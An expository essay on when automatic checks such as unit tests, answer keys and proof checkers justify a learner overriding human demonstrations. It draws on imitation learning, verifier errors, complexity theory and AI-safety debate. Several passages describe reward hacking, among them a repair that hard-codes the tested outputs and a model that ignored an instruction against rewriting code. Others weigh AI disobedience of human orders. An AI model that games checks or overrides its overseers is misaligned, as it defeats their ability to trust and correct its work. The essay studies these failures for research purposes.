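# When an automatic check justifies a learner in departing from human demonstrations

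## Human demonstrations, automatic checks and the question of departing from the teacher

Imitation learning trains a computer program on recorded examples of someone else doing a task. Each recorded action or answer is a demonstration, and whoever supplied it is the demonstrator, or teacher. Chess programs have learned this way from human games, and language models from answers that people wrote. The learner usually has good reason to defer to the teacher, since most of its information came from the teacher. Some tasks also have an automatic check, such as a proof checker or a suite of software tests, that accepts or rejects an answer regardless of who produced it. Such a check can accept an answer that the teacher would never have given. Whether the learner should then keep its own answer depends on exactly what the check has established.

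### What imitation rewards

In the basic case, each data point pairs a state (the situation the demonstrator faced) with the action the demonstrator took there (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, 2025). The learner uses these pairs to form a policy, its rule for producing actions or answers. A policy is usually a probability distribution that gives every possible action some chance.

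For example, a program should add up the whole numbers from 1 to n, but its loop stops one number early, so it returns 6 instead of 10 for n = 4. A company trains a language model on thousands of records of programmers repairing faults like this one. The state is the faulty program and the action is the repaired version. The programmers in these records make small repairs, correcting the loop and leaving everything else alone.

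Here x is the faulty program, y is the human repair, and π(y | x) is the probability the policy gives to that repair. Supervised fine-tuning, the usual name for imitation learning in language models, looks for the policy that maximises the average of log π(y | x) over all the demonstrations (Damani, Puri and colleagues, *Right in the Right Way*, 2026). The expression has no term for whether y works. Suppose ten programmers tried to repair the fault above. Seven extended the loop by one, and three moved its start from 1 to 0, which adds a zero to the sum and repairs nothing. The objective is highest when the policy proposes the good repair with probability 0.7 and the useless one with probability 0.3. A policy that always proposed the good repair would give three of the demonstrations a probability of zero, and because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, its average would be minus infinity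 too.

The theoretical literature uses "mistake" to mean a disagreement with the expert. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020), for example, describes behaviour cloning, the most direct form of imitation, as minimising the learner's mistakes "compared to the expert".

Language models reproduce human errors. In *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025) took 546 faults from Defects4J, a collection of real bugs from Java projects and their repairs. They gave seven language models the code before each faulty line and compared the line each model wrote next with the original bug and its repair. On average, a model wrote about 151 correct lines and 149 buggy ones, and 44.44% of the buggy lines were identical to the original human error. For GPT-4o, the share was 82.61%. The comparison is limited because it matched text without running the code, and the models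 are of GPT-4o's generation or older. Public code histories often include the repair as well as the bug, so a model could have learned the correct version and still produced the wrong one.

A learner that copies demonstrations can also miss what made them good. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account, describes a model trained on thousands of records in which a person searched, found the results inadequate, searched again with a better query and only then answered. The model learned what these records looked like, but on a real question it ran one search, got mediocre results and answered anyway.

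*Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a performance "ceiling" set by the quality of the demonstrations, and Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis note that imitation is not generally meant to outperform the expert. The chess experiment below shows that this ceiling is not absolute.

### Rewards and checks

Reinforcement learning uses a different signal, a number called the reward. *Reinforcement Learning* (Buffet, Pietquin and Weng, 2020) describes a learner that observes a state, acts, receives a reward and moves to a new state. By trial and error, it finds a policy that collects more reward. When an automatic check supplies the reward, 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The policy is trained to maximise the chance that its own answer passes, and it earns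 no extra reward for sounding like a human.

Suppose the model in the example proposes a repair that no programmer in its data would have written. It deletes the loop and returns n(n + 1)/2. This repair passes the tests, which check that n = 1, 4 and 100 give 1, 10 and 5050. The formula therefore earns full reward from the tests, but the imitation objective penalizes any probability the policy gives it, because that probability is taken from the human repairs.

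A check, or verifier, makes a comparison, and its result applies only to what it compares. The table lists the four main kinds of check. Its last three rows follow *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in such checks.

| Check | What it takes in | What it compares | What acceptance means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game rules | The moves of a game | Each move with the legal moves, and the final position with the conditions for winning | The player won this game against this opponent |
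| Answer key | The final answer from a longer response | That answer with a stored reference, by spelling, numerical tolerance or algebra | The final answer matches the reference; the reasoning behind it may be faulty |
| Unit tests | A program | The program's outputs on chosen inputs with the expected outputs | The program behaves as expected on those inputs |
| Proof checker | A statement and a proof, both in a formal language | Each step of the proof with the rules of the logic | The proof establishes the formal statement, which may or may not express the problem someone had in mind |

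Automatic checks differ in how much they establish. A chess win shows only who won one game, and the winner may have played several poor moves. A proof accepted by a checker such as Lean covers every case of the formal statement. Unit tests cover only the few inputs that someone chose to test.

A check can accept a wrong answer (a false positive) or reject a right one (a false negative). In the example, suppose that another part of the software calls the program with n = −3. There are no whole numbers to add, so the right result is 0. The human repair returns 0 because its loop never runs, but the formula returns 3. The tests still accept the formula because they contain no negative number. Gupta and Joshi describe a false negative in which a checker that compares spelling rejects "0.5" because the key has "1/2".

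Both definitions depend on what the designer of the check wanted. Gupta and Joshi point out that if the aim is valid reasoning, a correct final answer that rests on flawed steps is a false positive. Whether the tests were wrong about the formula also depends on the aim. They made no error if nobody will ever call the program with a negative number, but they may have made one if the company wanted a repair that its programmers could review in ten seconds.

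### Who is usually wrong

When a learner and its teacher disagree, the safe guess is that the learner has made a mistake. Suppose the programmers repair 95 out of 100 bugs correctly and the model repairs 80. At best, the model repairs all five bugs that the programmers got wrong and fails on 20 that they got right. It is then correct on five of the 25 bugs where exactly one side is correct, and any other assumption makes its share smaller. If the model always followed its own answer on such bugs, it would replace a good repair with a bad one at least four times out of five.

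The model's confidence does little to change this, because it grew out of the same demonstrations. Separating the five bugs from the 20 takes evidence that comes from neither the teacher nor the learner's own confidence. A check can supply that evidence. Running a program on n = 4 and looking for a 10 involves no judgement about who is the better programmer. Checking can also be much less work than writing the repair. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) calls the difference in difficulty between producing a good answer and recognising one a generation-verification gap. An occasional error does not by itself make a check's verdict worthless, but we have to calculate how few errors the check must make before its verdict outweighs the teacher's record.

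There is a practical reason to want such evidence. Crouse (2025), in *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?*, quotes the AI researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton, who argue that in mathematics, coding and science the knowledge extracted from human data "is rapidly approaching a limit". If they are right, a learner that always defers to human demonstrations will stop improving in the fields where good checks are easiest to find.

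### Scoring higher, being right and being entitled to act

People who say that a system has "surpassed" its teachers may mean that it scores higher than they do on average, that it is right in a particular case where they are wrong, or that it is entitled to act on its own answer rather than theirs. Evidence for one of these claims may give little or no support to the others.

A learner can achieve a higher average without a check during training. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) first prove a version of the ceiling. Under their assumptions, a perfect imitator of several teachers reproduces the average of their behaviour, so its expected score is the average of theirs and cannot exceed the best teacher's. They then show that a policy can exceed this ceiling by sampling at low temperature, which means choosing its most probable answer nearly every time instead of choosing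 answers in proportion to their probabilities. In the bug example, this turns 0.7 and 0.3 into almost 1 and 0. This amounts to a majority vote among the teachers, which removes mistakes that only a few of them make.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on chess. They trained one model only on games between players rated up to 1000 and another on players rated up to 1300, and at a temperature of 0.001 both played at a rating of about 1500. They used the rules of chess to measure the result, not to give a reward in training. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts. A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass its players, which Zhang and colleagues attributed to a lack of diversity in its data. Verma's claim that an imitator can at best equal its demonstrator is therefore too strong. But a vote can only select an answer that someone gave,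 so polling the ten programmers would not have produced n(n + 1)/2.

A learner's average accuracy does not settle whether it is right in a particular case. A model that repairs fewer bugs than its teachers can still repair a given bug correctly, and a chess program rated higher than all its teachers still plays some moves that a weaker player would correctly avoid. Before seeing an answer, an observer can use the average to estimate how likely it is to be right. Checking the answer itself adds evidence about that case, but only for the inputs the check covers. The tests support the formula for n = 1, 4 and 100, but they do not show whether it holds for n = −3.

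Damani and colleagues ran an experiment similar to the bug example. They used 22,000 human repairs of Python competition programs, each with unit tests, and trained versions of one seven-billion-parameter language model either to imitate the repairs or to pass the tests. The model trained on imitation made small edits like those humans make and often failed to fix the bug. The model trained on test results passed considerably more often, largely by rewriting programs from scratch. Damani and colleagues infer that the style of a repair is easier to learn from examples than its correctness, because every example shows the style but only implies the correctness. The test-trained model started from the general-purpose version, not the imitation-trained one, so the experiment does not show a model abandoning human habits it had already acquired.

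The prompt in that experiment told every model to correct the code and not to rewrite everything. The test-trained model rewrote it anyway, and the tests could not check whether it had followed the instruction. This matters for entitlement, because a repair can pass every test and still be something its users had asked the model not to do. Offering the formula to a programmer for review is a modest step compared with overriding, which means acting on the learner's own answer where it conflicts with what the demonstrator did or would do. Here, overriding would mean installing the formula without any review.

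Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) model this problem formally in *Should Robots be Obedient?*. In their model, a human knows what she wants but sometimes gives orders that do not serve it. A robot must infer what she wants from her orders, and it can then obey or disobey. They define the robot's advantage as the extra reward it expects from its own choice over the ordered one, which can be positive only if the robot sometimes disobeys. A robot with a correct model of the human never does worse on average than one that always obeys, and it does better unless her orders are always the best ones.

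The result depends on the robot having the right model. When Milli and colleagues removed features the human cared about, the robot disobeyed more than it should have, and in some cases it would have done better to obey every order. They recommend that practical systems err on the side of obedience. A test suite has much the same limitation. It lists some of what the company wants from a repair but may leave out negative inputs, readability and the size of the change. People consider all of these when they make repairs, even though no one has written them down. A passed test is therefore a better reason to believe the formula works on the tested inputs than to install it without review.

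The evidence tests some of these claims better than others. Games give the cleanest measurements of average strength because their rules settle who won, but few other tasks have such complete rules. Training experiments with language models can compare imitation with checked rewards on the same tasks, and can show which signal produced a gain if the starting models match. Published proofs, algorithms and constructions provide evidence about particular cases, since an outsider can rerun the check on the disputed answer. Audits of faulty checks measure how often they accept wrong answers and whether training makes a learner produce more of them. Entitlement is the hardest claim to test in a laboratory, and the most direct evidence on it comes from records of real use, where somebody has to decide whether to install the repair and live with the result.

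## Theory: why checking an answer can be easier than producing it

The tests in the bug example take a fraction of a second to run on the formula n(n + 1)/2. Finding the formula takes longer, because somebody has to notice that the numbers from 1 to n can be paired so that every pair has the same sum. Computer scientists have studied this difference for decades, mostly by counting how many steps a computer needs for each job.

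### Problems whose answers are quick to check

8,633 is the product of two primes. To find them by trial division, a computer divides by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on, and first gets no remainder at the 24th prime, 89. Someone given 89 and 97 can check them with one multiplication. The difference in work grows quickly with the size of the number. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) gives the example of two 1000-digit primes. A computer can multiply them in a split second, but trial division would have to go through more than 10⁹⁹⁵ primes to find them. Better methods exist, but nobody has published one that could factor such a number on an ordinary computer in a practical amount of time.

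Complexity theory describes this difference with two classes of yes-or-no problems. A problem is in P if a computer can solve it in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. A problem is in NP if every "yes" has a short piece of evidence, called a certificate, that a computer can check in polynomial time. For example, 89 is a certificate for the question "Does 8,633 have a factor between 2 and 90?" Every problem in P is also in NP, because a computer that can solve a problem quickly can check an answer by solving the problem again.

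Most computer scientists believe that NP contains problems that are not in P, but this conjecture, usually written P ≠ NP, is unproven. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) write in *The Future of Facts* that for many problems producing a solution is "provably harder" than checking one, but no one has proved this for problems in NP. Even a proof of the conjecture would not settle the factoring example, since factoring could be easy even if other problems in NP are hard. The conjecture also concerns how the number of steps grows with input size on the hardest inputs, so it can't be used to estimate how hard a particular software repair is.

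The definition of NP requires short certificates only for "yes" answers. If the question is whether a program gives a wrong result on some input, one failing test proves that the answer is "yes". For the formula, n = −3 is a certificate, because a single run returns 3 where the right result is 0. If the question is whether the program is right on every input, a single run can't establish a "yes", and a short certificate may not exist, so passing a test suite rarely proves that a program is correct.

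### Measuring the gap in a language model

Complexity theory assumes a checker that makes no mistakes. A language model that grades its own answers makes plenty, so we need to measure how much its grading helps. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, propose a measure that involves two models, a generator f that produces answers and a verifier g that scores them. J(f) is the generator's average result, which is simply the share of right answers when each answer is either right or wrong. The scores from g then change the generator's probabilities:

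new probability of answer y to question x ∝ f(y | x) · w(score that g gives to y)

The function w turns a score into a weight. In the simplest version it is 1 for a score above some threshold and 0 otherwise, so the procedure throws away every answer with a low score. The generation-verification gap is the improvement that results:

gap(f, g) = J(f reweighted by g's scores) − J(f)

Suppose a model answers the same question 100 times, giving 30 right answers and 70 wrong ones. The table shows what four different graders would do with these answers.

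| Grader | Right answers kept | Wrong answers kept | Share right among those kept | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every right answer and no wrong one | 30 | 0 | 100% | +70 points |
| Accepts 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones | 24 | 14 | 63.2% | +33.2 points |
| Accepts half of the answers at random | 15 | 35 | 30% | 0 |
| Accepts 60% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones | 18 | 49 | 26.9% | −3.1 points |

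The gap is positive only if some answers are right and the grader accepts right answers at a higher rate than wrong ones. If all 100 answers were wrong, even the perfect grader would have nothing to keep. Song and colleagues also define a relative gap, which divides the gain by the room for improvement on each question. For the 80% grader, that is 33.2 out of 70, or about 47%. The relative gap allows for the fact that a model with 99% accuracy can gain at most one point, and that its few remaining errors are likely to be subtle.

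A positive gap means the answers that survive the filter are better on average than the model's unfiltered answers, but the model itself stays the same until someone trains it on them. If training reproduces the filtered distribution with a small error, the model improves by at least the gap minus that error.

Song and colleagues measured the gap on open models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, with up to 72 billion parameters. The models date from 2024 or earlier and are much weaker than current ones. For each question, a model produced 128 answers and then graded every one, for example by giving it a mark out of ten with reasons. On school-level mathematics problems, the smallest models had no positive gap under nearly all the grading methods, even though they got a fair number of problems right. Exceptions included a gap of 3.39 points for a half-billion-parameter Qwen model under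 one method. Among larger models, the relative gap grew with the amount of training computation, at least for the more stable methods. When one model graded another's answers, the gap widened with a stronger grader and narrowed with a stronger generator, because the stronger generator's mistakes were harder to spot.

Song and colleagues' results on Sudoku show that a task can be easy to check in theory while a particular model still fails to check it. A few lines of ordinary code can check a solution to their four-by-four puzzles without error, by confirming that no number repeats in a row, column or box. Among the Qwen-2 models, only the largest benefited from checking its own solutions. It solved 8.82% of the puzzles, and about 26% of the solutions it kept after checking were right, a gap of 16.99 points. The three smaller models had gaps within a tenth of a point of zero. Song and colleagues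 suggest that the models had seen people check mathematics during training but had rarely seen anyone check a Sudoku.

Even the largest models gained almost nothing on trivia questions. On 3,610 questions from the Natural Questions collection, the gap stayed below one point at every size of Qwen-2, although the largest model answered 41.45% correctly. Song and colleagues had expected this, because a model that has never learned a fact can't use it to check an answer.

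Song and colleagues also repeated the procedure, training each model on the answers it had accepted and then having it generate and grade again. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. Single answers became more accurate, but with many attempts per question, the share of questions with at least one right answer fell. They think the models rejected right answers that were rare. No new information entered the loop, and the same is true of training on a model's own majority vote.

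Models can also be trained to grade answers. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, trained three Qwen models either to solve mathematics problems or only to judge whether their own solutions were right. The models trained only to judge became about as good at solving problems as those trained to solve them. With judgment training, the largest model, which has seven billion parameters, averaged 38.4% across six benchmarks, compared with 38.9% with training to solve, and used about a quarter as much text to reach its answers. Training to solve problems improved judging less reliably. It left the smallest model's accuracy in judging a different model's solutions almost unchanged, lowered the middle one's by 4.63 points and raised the largest one's by 4.38. The labels used to train judging all came from a program that compared the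 models' answers with a stored key, so the models improved their checking with outside information that Song's self-training loop did not have.

### Recognising a fact and recalling it

Facts need separate treatment because nobody can work out a fact like the capital of France through effort alone. Davidson and colleagues invented 150 facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease, and trained models from four families on sentences that stated them. After each pass through the sentences, they asked a model to supply the fact and to judge whether a given version of it was true. The models learned to recognise the facts before they could produce them, though the gap usually closed as training went on. After later training on unrelated facts, the models' ability to produce the invented facts collapsed, while their ability to recognise them faded more slowly and stayed higher.

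They found a similar pattern in commercial models. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 on a low reasoning setting gave the right score 50% of the time. It accepted a correct score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. The 50% is not directly comparable with the other two figures, because guessing gets half of all yes-or-no questions right but almost never produces the right basketball score. The checks still help to settle disputes. If Alice proposes the correct score and Bob a wrong one, and the model's two verdicts are independent, it accepts only Alice's about 70% of the time and only Bob's 2.4% of the time. Otherwise it accepts both or neither.

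Song and colleagues found almost no gap for facts, but their models were older and smaller than GPT 5.4 and graded their own answers. A model already rates its own wrong answers as plausible, so it may find them harder to reject than errors from another source. This suggests that when a learner disagrees with its teacher, its memory may be more useful for checking the teacher's answer than for checking its own.

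A model's memory can also be out of date. When Davidson and colleagues replaced an invented fact with a new version and continued training, the models produced the new answer but still accepted the old one. If a teacher gave the outdated answer and a learner gave the current one, a check based on such a model would accept both.

### Why training through a reward model can help

Companies often train language models using comparisons in which a person sees two answers and picks the better one. They can adjust the policy directly to make the preferred answers more likely, or they can use the comparisons to train a reward model, a network that scores each answer, and then use reinforcement learning to find a policy that scores well. The second method is more complicated but usually works better. Swamy and colleagues ask how that is possible. The data processing inequality implies that a reward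 model cannot contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons used to train it. The policy's new answers add no information about those preferences either, because the reward model scores them instead of a person.

Swamy and colleagues prove that under ideal conditions the two methods give exactly the same policy. Both start from a standard formula for preferences, the Bradley–Terry model:

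probability that a person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r is the score of an answer. Direct fitting sets it to the logarithm of the probability that the policy π gives the answer, r(A) = log π(A). If the policy gives A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.2, the formula predicts that people prefer A to B 75% of the time. Training adjusts π until such predictions fit the recorded comparisons as well as possible.

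The other method fits r as a separate reward model and then looks for a policy that earns a high reward while keeping its answers varied. The best such policy gives each answer a probability proportional to e^r. Suppose the reward model can represent all scores of the form log π and no others. The best fit to the comparisons is then the same log π that direct fitting finds. Since e^(log π) = π, reinforcement learning returns the same policy as direct fitting. The proof assumes that both methods find the true optimum. A similar result holds when training also keeps the policy close to its starting point, if we further assume that the model can represent the optimal policy.

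In practice, the two methods gave different results when Swamy and colleagues used them to train models to summarise text, with the same starting model, comparisons and optimiser. Across different amounts of data, the policies trained through a reward model had win rates about 10 to 12 percentage points higher than the directly fitted ones, with GPT-4o as the judge. They tested several explanations for the gap. One was that extra examples made the search for a good policy easier, but performance barely changed when they nearly tripled the number of prompts for which the reward model scored new answers.

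One proposed explanation is that a simple check is easier to learn than a complicated policy. In a maze, for example, a good route is one that reaches the exit without crossing a wall, and a few examples can teach that rule. A policy has to specify which way to turn at every junction, and learning this directly takes examples from every junction. If neural networks learn simple functions from less data, a reward model can learn the rule for good routes from too few comparisons to teach the turns. Reinforcement learning then works out the turns by computation. It considers only policies that are best under some simple rule, whereas direct fitting has to search through all policies.

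If this explanation is right, the advantage should disappear when checking is no simpler than producing. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways. When they shortened the summaries to two words, which leaves almost no planning to do, the advantage shrank to about one percentage point. It vanished when they replaced human preferences with a measure that counts how many words a summary shares, in order, with one particular human summary. To score well on that measure, a reward model has to encode the human summary itself, and a policy that encoded it could just copy it out.

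These experiments support the explanation but do not prove it. Nearly all of them used one task and one family of models, and Swamy and colleagues say that the other factors they tested may still contribute. They also expect the advantage to disappear with unlimited comparisons, because enough data would specify the right policy directly. The explanation is about how efficiently a learner uses the information in its data, and gives no reason to think that a learned reward can correct a mistake present in all the comparisons.

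An external check can bring in information from outside the demonstrations. In the bug example, the tests contain the expected result 5050 for n = 100. If none of the human repairs mention that number, the learner cannot work out from them that the company expects it, however much it processes them. Each pass or fail adds at most one bit of information about a new answer, and about 0.88 bits if the verdict is perfectly reliable and the model is right 30% of the time. A reward model trained on old comparisons can also score a new answer, but its score depends only on those comparisons and the answer itself.

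A proof checker instead carries out computation that the learner skipped or got wrong. The statement and the proof already determine whether the proof is valid, just as 8,633 already determines its prime factors, 89 and 97. Neither result is new information in the information-theoretic sense, which ignores how much computation it takes to derive them. But a learner with limited computing power may have all the facts it needs to recognise a bad step in a long proof and still miss it.

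### When checking is the harder job

Problems in NP have easily checked answers by definition, so even if checking is easier than solving for many of them, it does not follow that checking is easier in general. Critics of that broader claim point to tasks where checking is harder. You can multiply two primes to make a number with exactly two prime factors, but deciding whether somebody else's 2000-digit number has exactly two can be extremely hard, and nobody knows a fast method that always works. The halting problem is a more extreme example. Anyone can write a program that prints a word and stops, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop.

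One reply is that a check does not have to judge every possible answer. Whoever made the 2000-digit number can hand over the two primes, and a computer can quickly multiply them and confirm that each is prime. A customer who wants a program that stops can ask for a proof that it does and reject any program without one. This policy rejects some programs that would stop, but it never accepts one that would run forever. In the bug example, the company could refuse every repair that its programmers cannot follow. If they did not know the algebra, the company would lose the formula but still have the human repair.

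The reply works less well when someone benefits from hiding a fault. A programmer can write secure software by sticking to methods known to be safe, but a reviewer of a stranger's program has to consider every place where an attacker could have hidden a weakness. Confirming a reported weakness is usually easy, but fixing every reported weakness does not show that none are left. A learner can create the same difficulty without intending to deceive, because training rewards whatever the check accepts, including answers with faults that the check misses.

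We therefore have to judge case by case whether a task is easier to check than to do. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei gives examples of tasks that are easier to check and tasks that are not. A Sudoku takes a long time to solve but moments to check. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as computing it. Checking every claim in an essay can take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a few seconds, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years. Wei also counts a large website as easy to check, since any visitor can see whether it works. However, visitors can judge only the pages they see, and cannot tell whether the site stores passwords safely.

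Wei points out that people can make a task easier to check by doing some of the work in advance. Someone who solves a competition problem once can write an answer key, and a computer can then check thousands of attempts against it. Test suites do the same for software. Somebody still has to find the answer or choose the tests. If that person is also the learner's teacher, a mistake in the answer key can make the check accept the teacher's wrong answer and reject the learner's right one.

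Wei then proposes a "verifier's law", that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how well people can verify the results. He lists five conditions that help: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the results closely follow true quality, and solutions are easy to rank from better to worse. As evidence, he observes that AI systems have so far solved most of the benchmarks that researchers have proposed. But, as he also notes, benchmarks that are hard to check rarely become popular, so this record contains few of the tasks that would test the law. The conditions are more useful as questions to ask about a particular check.

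### Using an opponent to help the checker

A checker that can ask questions, instead of only examining a finished answer, can sometimes confirm claims for which nobody knows a short written proof. Computer scientists call such an exchange an interactive proof. Suppose a powerful computer, the prover, claims that two networks of points and lines are different, meaning that no relabelling of the points turns one into the other. The checker secretly picks one of the networks, shuffles its labels and asks the prover which one it was. The prover can always tell if the networks are different, but if they are the same apart from their labels, the shuffled copy gives no clue and the prover can only guess. A false claim therefore has less than a one-in-a-million chance of surviving 20 rounds.

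The checker in this exchange does not need to trust the prover or match its computing power, but it must make its choices at random and keep them secret. The claim must also be precise enough for such a test to exist. Under these conditions, interactive proofs can establish every "yes" answer in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE contains all of NP and probably much more.

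*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) applies a related idea to AI systems more capable than their human supervisors. Two AI systems answer a question and take turns arguing, and a human judge decides which made the most true and useful statements. Each system tries only to win, so it has a reason to point out the other's mistakes.

"AI safety via debate" compares kinds of supervision to complexity classes by modeling the human judge as a fast program, H. If H has to answer the questions itself, it can handle only problems in P. The paper likens this to imitation, which it says cannot go beyond its training data except by removing unsystematic errors. The chess models that outplayed their teachers fit that exception. If H instead judges a proposed answer x, the question becomes whether there is an x that H accepts, and the system can solve problems in NP. If an opponent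 can reply with a counterargument y, the question is whether there is an x that H accepts whatever y the opponent chooses. Each further reply adds another "for every" or "there exists", and when the number of replies can grow with the length of the question, debate reaches PSPACE.

Irving and colleagues show how this works for counting primes. There are six primes below 16, but suppose Alice claims there are seven. She has to split her count between the two halves of the range, so she claims four primes from 0 to 7 and three from 8 to 15. Bob knows that the second half contains only 11 and 13, so he challenges it. Alice then claims one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15, and Bob challenges the second count. After two more splits, Alice has to claim that 15 is prime. Until then the judge has only had to add small numbers, and now only has to check whether 15 is prime. Each challenge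 halves the range, so a dispute about all the numbers of up to 1,000 binary digits would take about 1,000 challenges, although nobody could check every number in that range.

The method works only if Bob can find the half that contains the error. In this example he has to know the true counts, which for very large ranges could take more computation than any real system has. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming that both debaters play perfectly. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) instead limits the debaters' computing time as well as the judge's. One debater's payoff is the probability that the judge accepts, and the other's is the probability that it rejects. If someone has found a suitable set of rules for a task, the debater arguing for the correct answer can always expect the higher payoff, even within the time limit, but the guarantee doesn't cover other tasks.

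Irving and colleagues state the main assumption of debate as "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and say only experiments can show whether it holds in a given setting. They call their comparison with complexity classes an analogy, since human judges are inconsistent and training may not produce perfect debaters. In their own experiment, two debaters chose a few pixels from an image of a handwritten digit to reveal to the judge, a program that saw only those pixels. With six pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. However, the debaters could not misreport a pixel's value, so the experiment avoids much of the difficulty of debates in ordinary language, where debaters can make false statements.

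A single critic can help with software in a similar way. In a talk called *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Jan Leike gives the example of a language model that writes an entire code base, where a human reviewer would probably miss some subtle bugs. If a second model points to a possible bug, the reviewer only has to decide whether it is real. In the formula example, a critic that suggested n = −3 would let the company find the fault with one run. If the critic found nothing, that would be evidence that the formula is correct only to the extent that the critic usually finds faults.

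Prover-verifier games use the same division of roles to train the checker itself. One model, the prover, learns to write answers with supporting arguments, and a weaker model, the verifier, learns to tell sound arguments from misleading ones. The aim is a prover whose arguments a limited checker can follow. The verifier needs reliable labels for which answers are right, and it must train on misleading arguments as skilful as those it will later have to judge. If it trains only on clumsy ones, a prover that finds a more convincing misleading argument can get a wrong answer accepted.

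## Theory: how reliable a check must be to outweigh the teacher

When a learner and its teacher disagree, a check can justify choosing the learner's answer only if it accepts right answers more often than wrong ones, by enough to outweigh the teacher's greater accuracy. We can calculate the required margin if we know how often the teacher and the learner are right.

### One disagreement, worked through

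Suppose a teacher and a learner both answer 1,000 yes/no questions. The teacher is right 95% of the time and the learner 80%. Their errors are independent, so the learner is right 80% of the time whether or not the teacher is right. The teacher gets 50 questions wrong, and the learner gets 40 of those right. The teacher gets 950 right, and the learner gets 190 of those wrong. With only two possible answers, they disagree whenever exactly one of them is right, which happens 230 times. The learner is right in 40 of these disagreements, or 17%.

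Suppose a check examines the learner's answer whenever the learner and teacher disagree, and the learner overrides the teacher if its answer passes. The table gives average results for two checks, for always overriding, and for never overriding.

| When the learner overrides | Teacher's errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Learner right when it overrides | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
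| Never | 0 | 0 | – | 95% |
| Always | 40 | 190 | 17% | 80% |
| After passing a check that accepts 98% of right and 2% of wrong answers | 39.2 | 3.8 | 91% | 98.5% |
| After passing a check that accepts 98% of right and 30% of wrong answers | 39.2 | 57 | 41% | 93.2% |

The last check rejects 70% of wrong answers, but relying on it is still worse than always following the teacher. When the learner and the teacher disagree, the learner gives almost five wrong answers for every right one, so accepting the remaining 30% of wrong answers produces more bad overrides than good ones.

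The general rule follows from comparing the two middle columns. Let T and L be the shares of questions that the teacher and the learner get right, a the share of right answers the check accepts, and b the share of wrong answers it accepts. Overriding after a pass does more good than harm if

L(1 − T) · a > (1 − L)T · b

or, after rearranging,

a / b > [T / (1 − T)] ÷ [L / (1 − L)]

The right-hand side is the teacher's odds of being right divided by the learner's. Here those odds are 19 to 1 and 4 to 1, so the ratio of the two acceptance rates must exceed 19/4, or 4.75. The good check has a ratio of 49 and the bad one 3.3. A check that accepts 98% of right answers could accept up to about 20% of wrong ones and still be worth following.

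The threshold rises steeply with the teacher's accuracy. If the teacher were right 99.9% of the time, the ratio would have to exceed about 250. No check that accepts 2% of wrong answers can reach that, because its ratio is at most 50. If the learner were as good as the teacher, any ratio above 1 would be enough.

The rule assumes that correcting an error does as much good as spoiling a right answer does harm, which is often untrue. Suppose a bad repair to working software does ten times as much harm as a good repair to broken software does good. The threshold is then 47.5, and the check with a ratio of 49 barely exceeds it.

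It also assumes that the learner's errors are independent of the teacher's, which is doubtful if the learner learned from the teacher. Suppose the learner is still right 80% of the time overall, but answers correctly only 10 of the 50 questions the teacher gets wrong, instead of 40. It must then be wrong on 160 of the questions the teacher gets right. The threshold rises from 4.75 to 16, and an answer that passes the good check is right 75% of the time instead of 91%.

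The check's errors can also be correlated with the teacher's. For example, an answer key that the teacher wrote would reject the learner's answer in all 40 of the disagreements where the learner is right. Both acceptance rates therefore have to be measured on the disputed questions, since the rates on ordinary answers may differ.

### What searching does to the error rate

In the example the learner submits one answer and the check accepts 2% of wrong ones. A learner can also generate many candidates and submit whichever one passes. If it generates 100 wrong candidates and the check's errors on them are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

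1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

A pass at the end of such a search is weak evidence. Even if the search always succeeded on questions the learner could answer, it would also succeed on 87% of those the learner could not, so a pass would be only about 1.15 times as likely when the learner could answer. To bring the chance of a false pass over 100 candidates back down to 2%, the check could accept only about one wrong answer in 5,000.

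This calculation also makes the simplifying assumption that wrong repairs pass or fail independently. Unit tests give the same verdict each time, so 100 repairs with the same fault all pass or all fail, and the chance of a false pass stays near 2%. But a learner that directs its search at the tests can produce false passes far more often than the calculation suggests. For example, one wrong repair to the summing program stores the results 1, 10 and 5050 for the three tested inputs and returns 0 for everything else. Random attempts would rarely produce this repair, but it passes the tests every time.

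Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, show that false positives put a cap on what repeated attempts can achieve. Take one question on which each attempt is right with probability r. If the learner keeps trying until something passes, the answer it ends up with is right with probability

r · a / [r · a + (1 − r) · b]

This expression does not depend on the number of attempts. More attempts make the learner more likely to submit an answer, but they do not make that answer more likely to be right.

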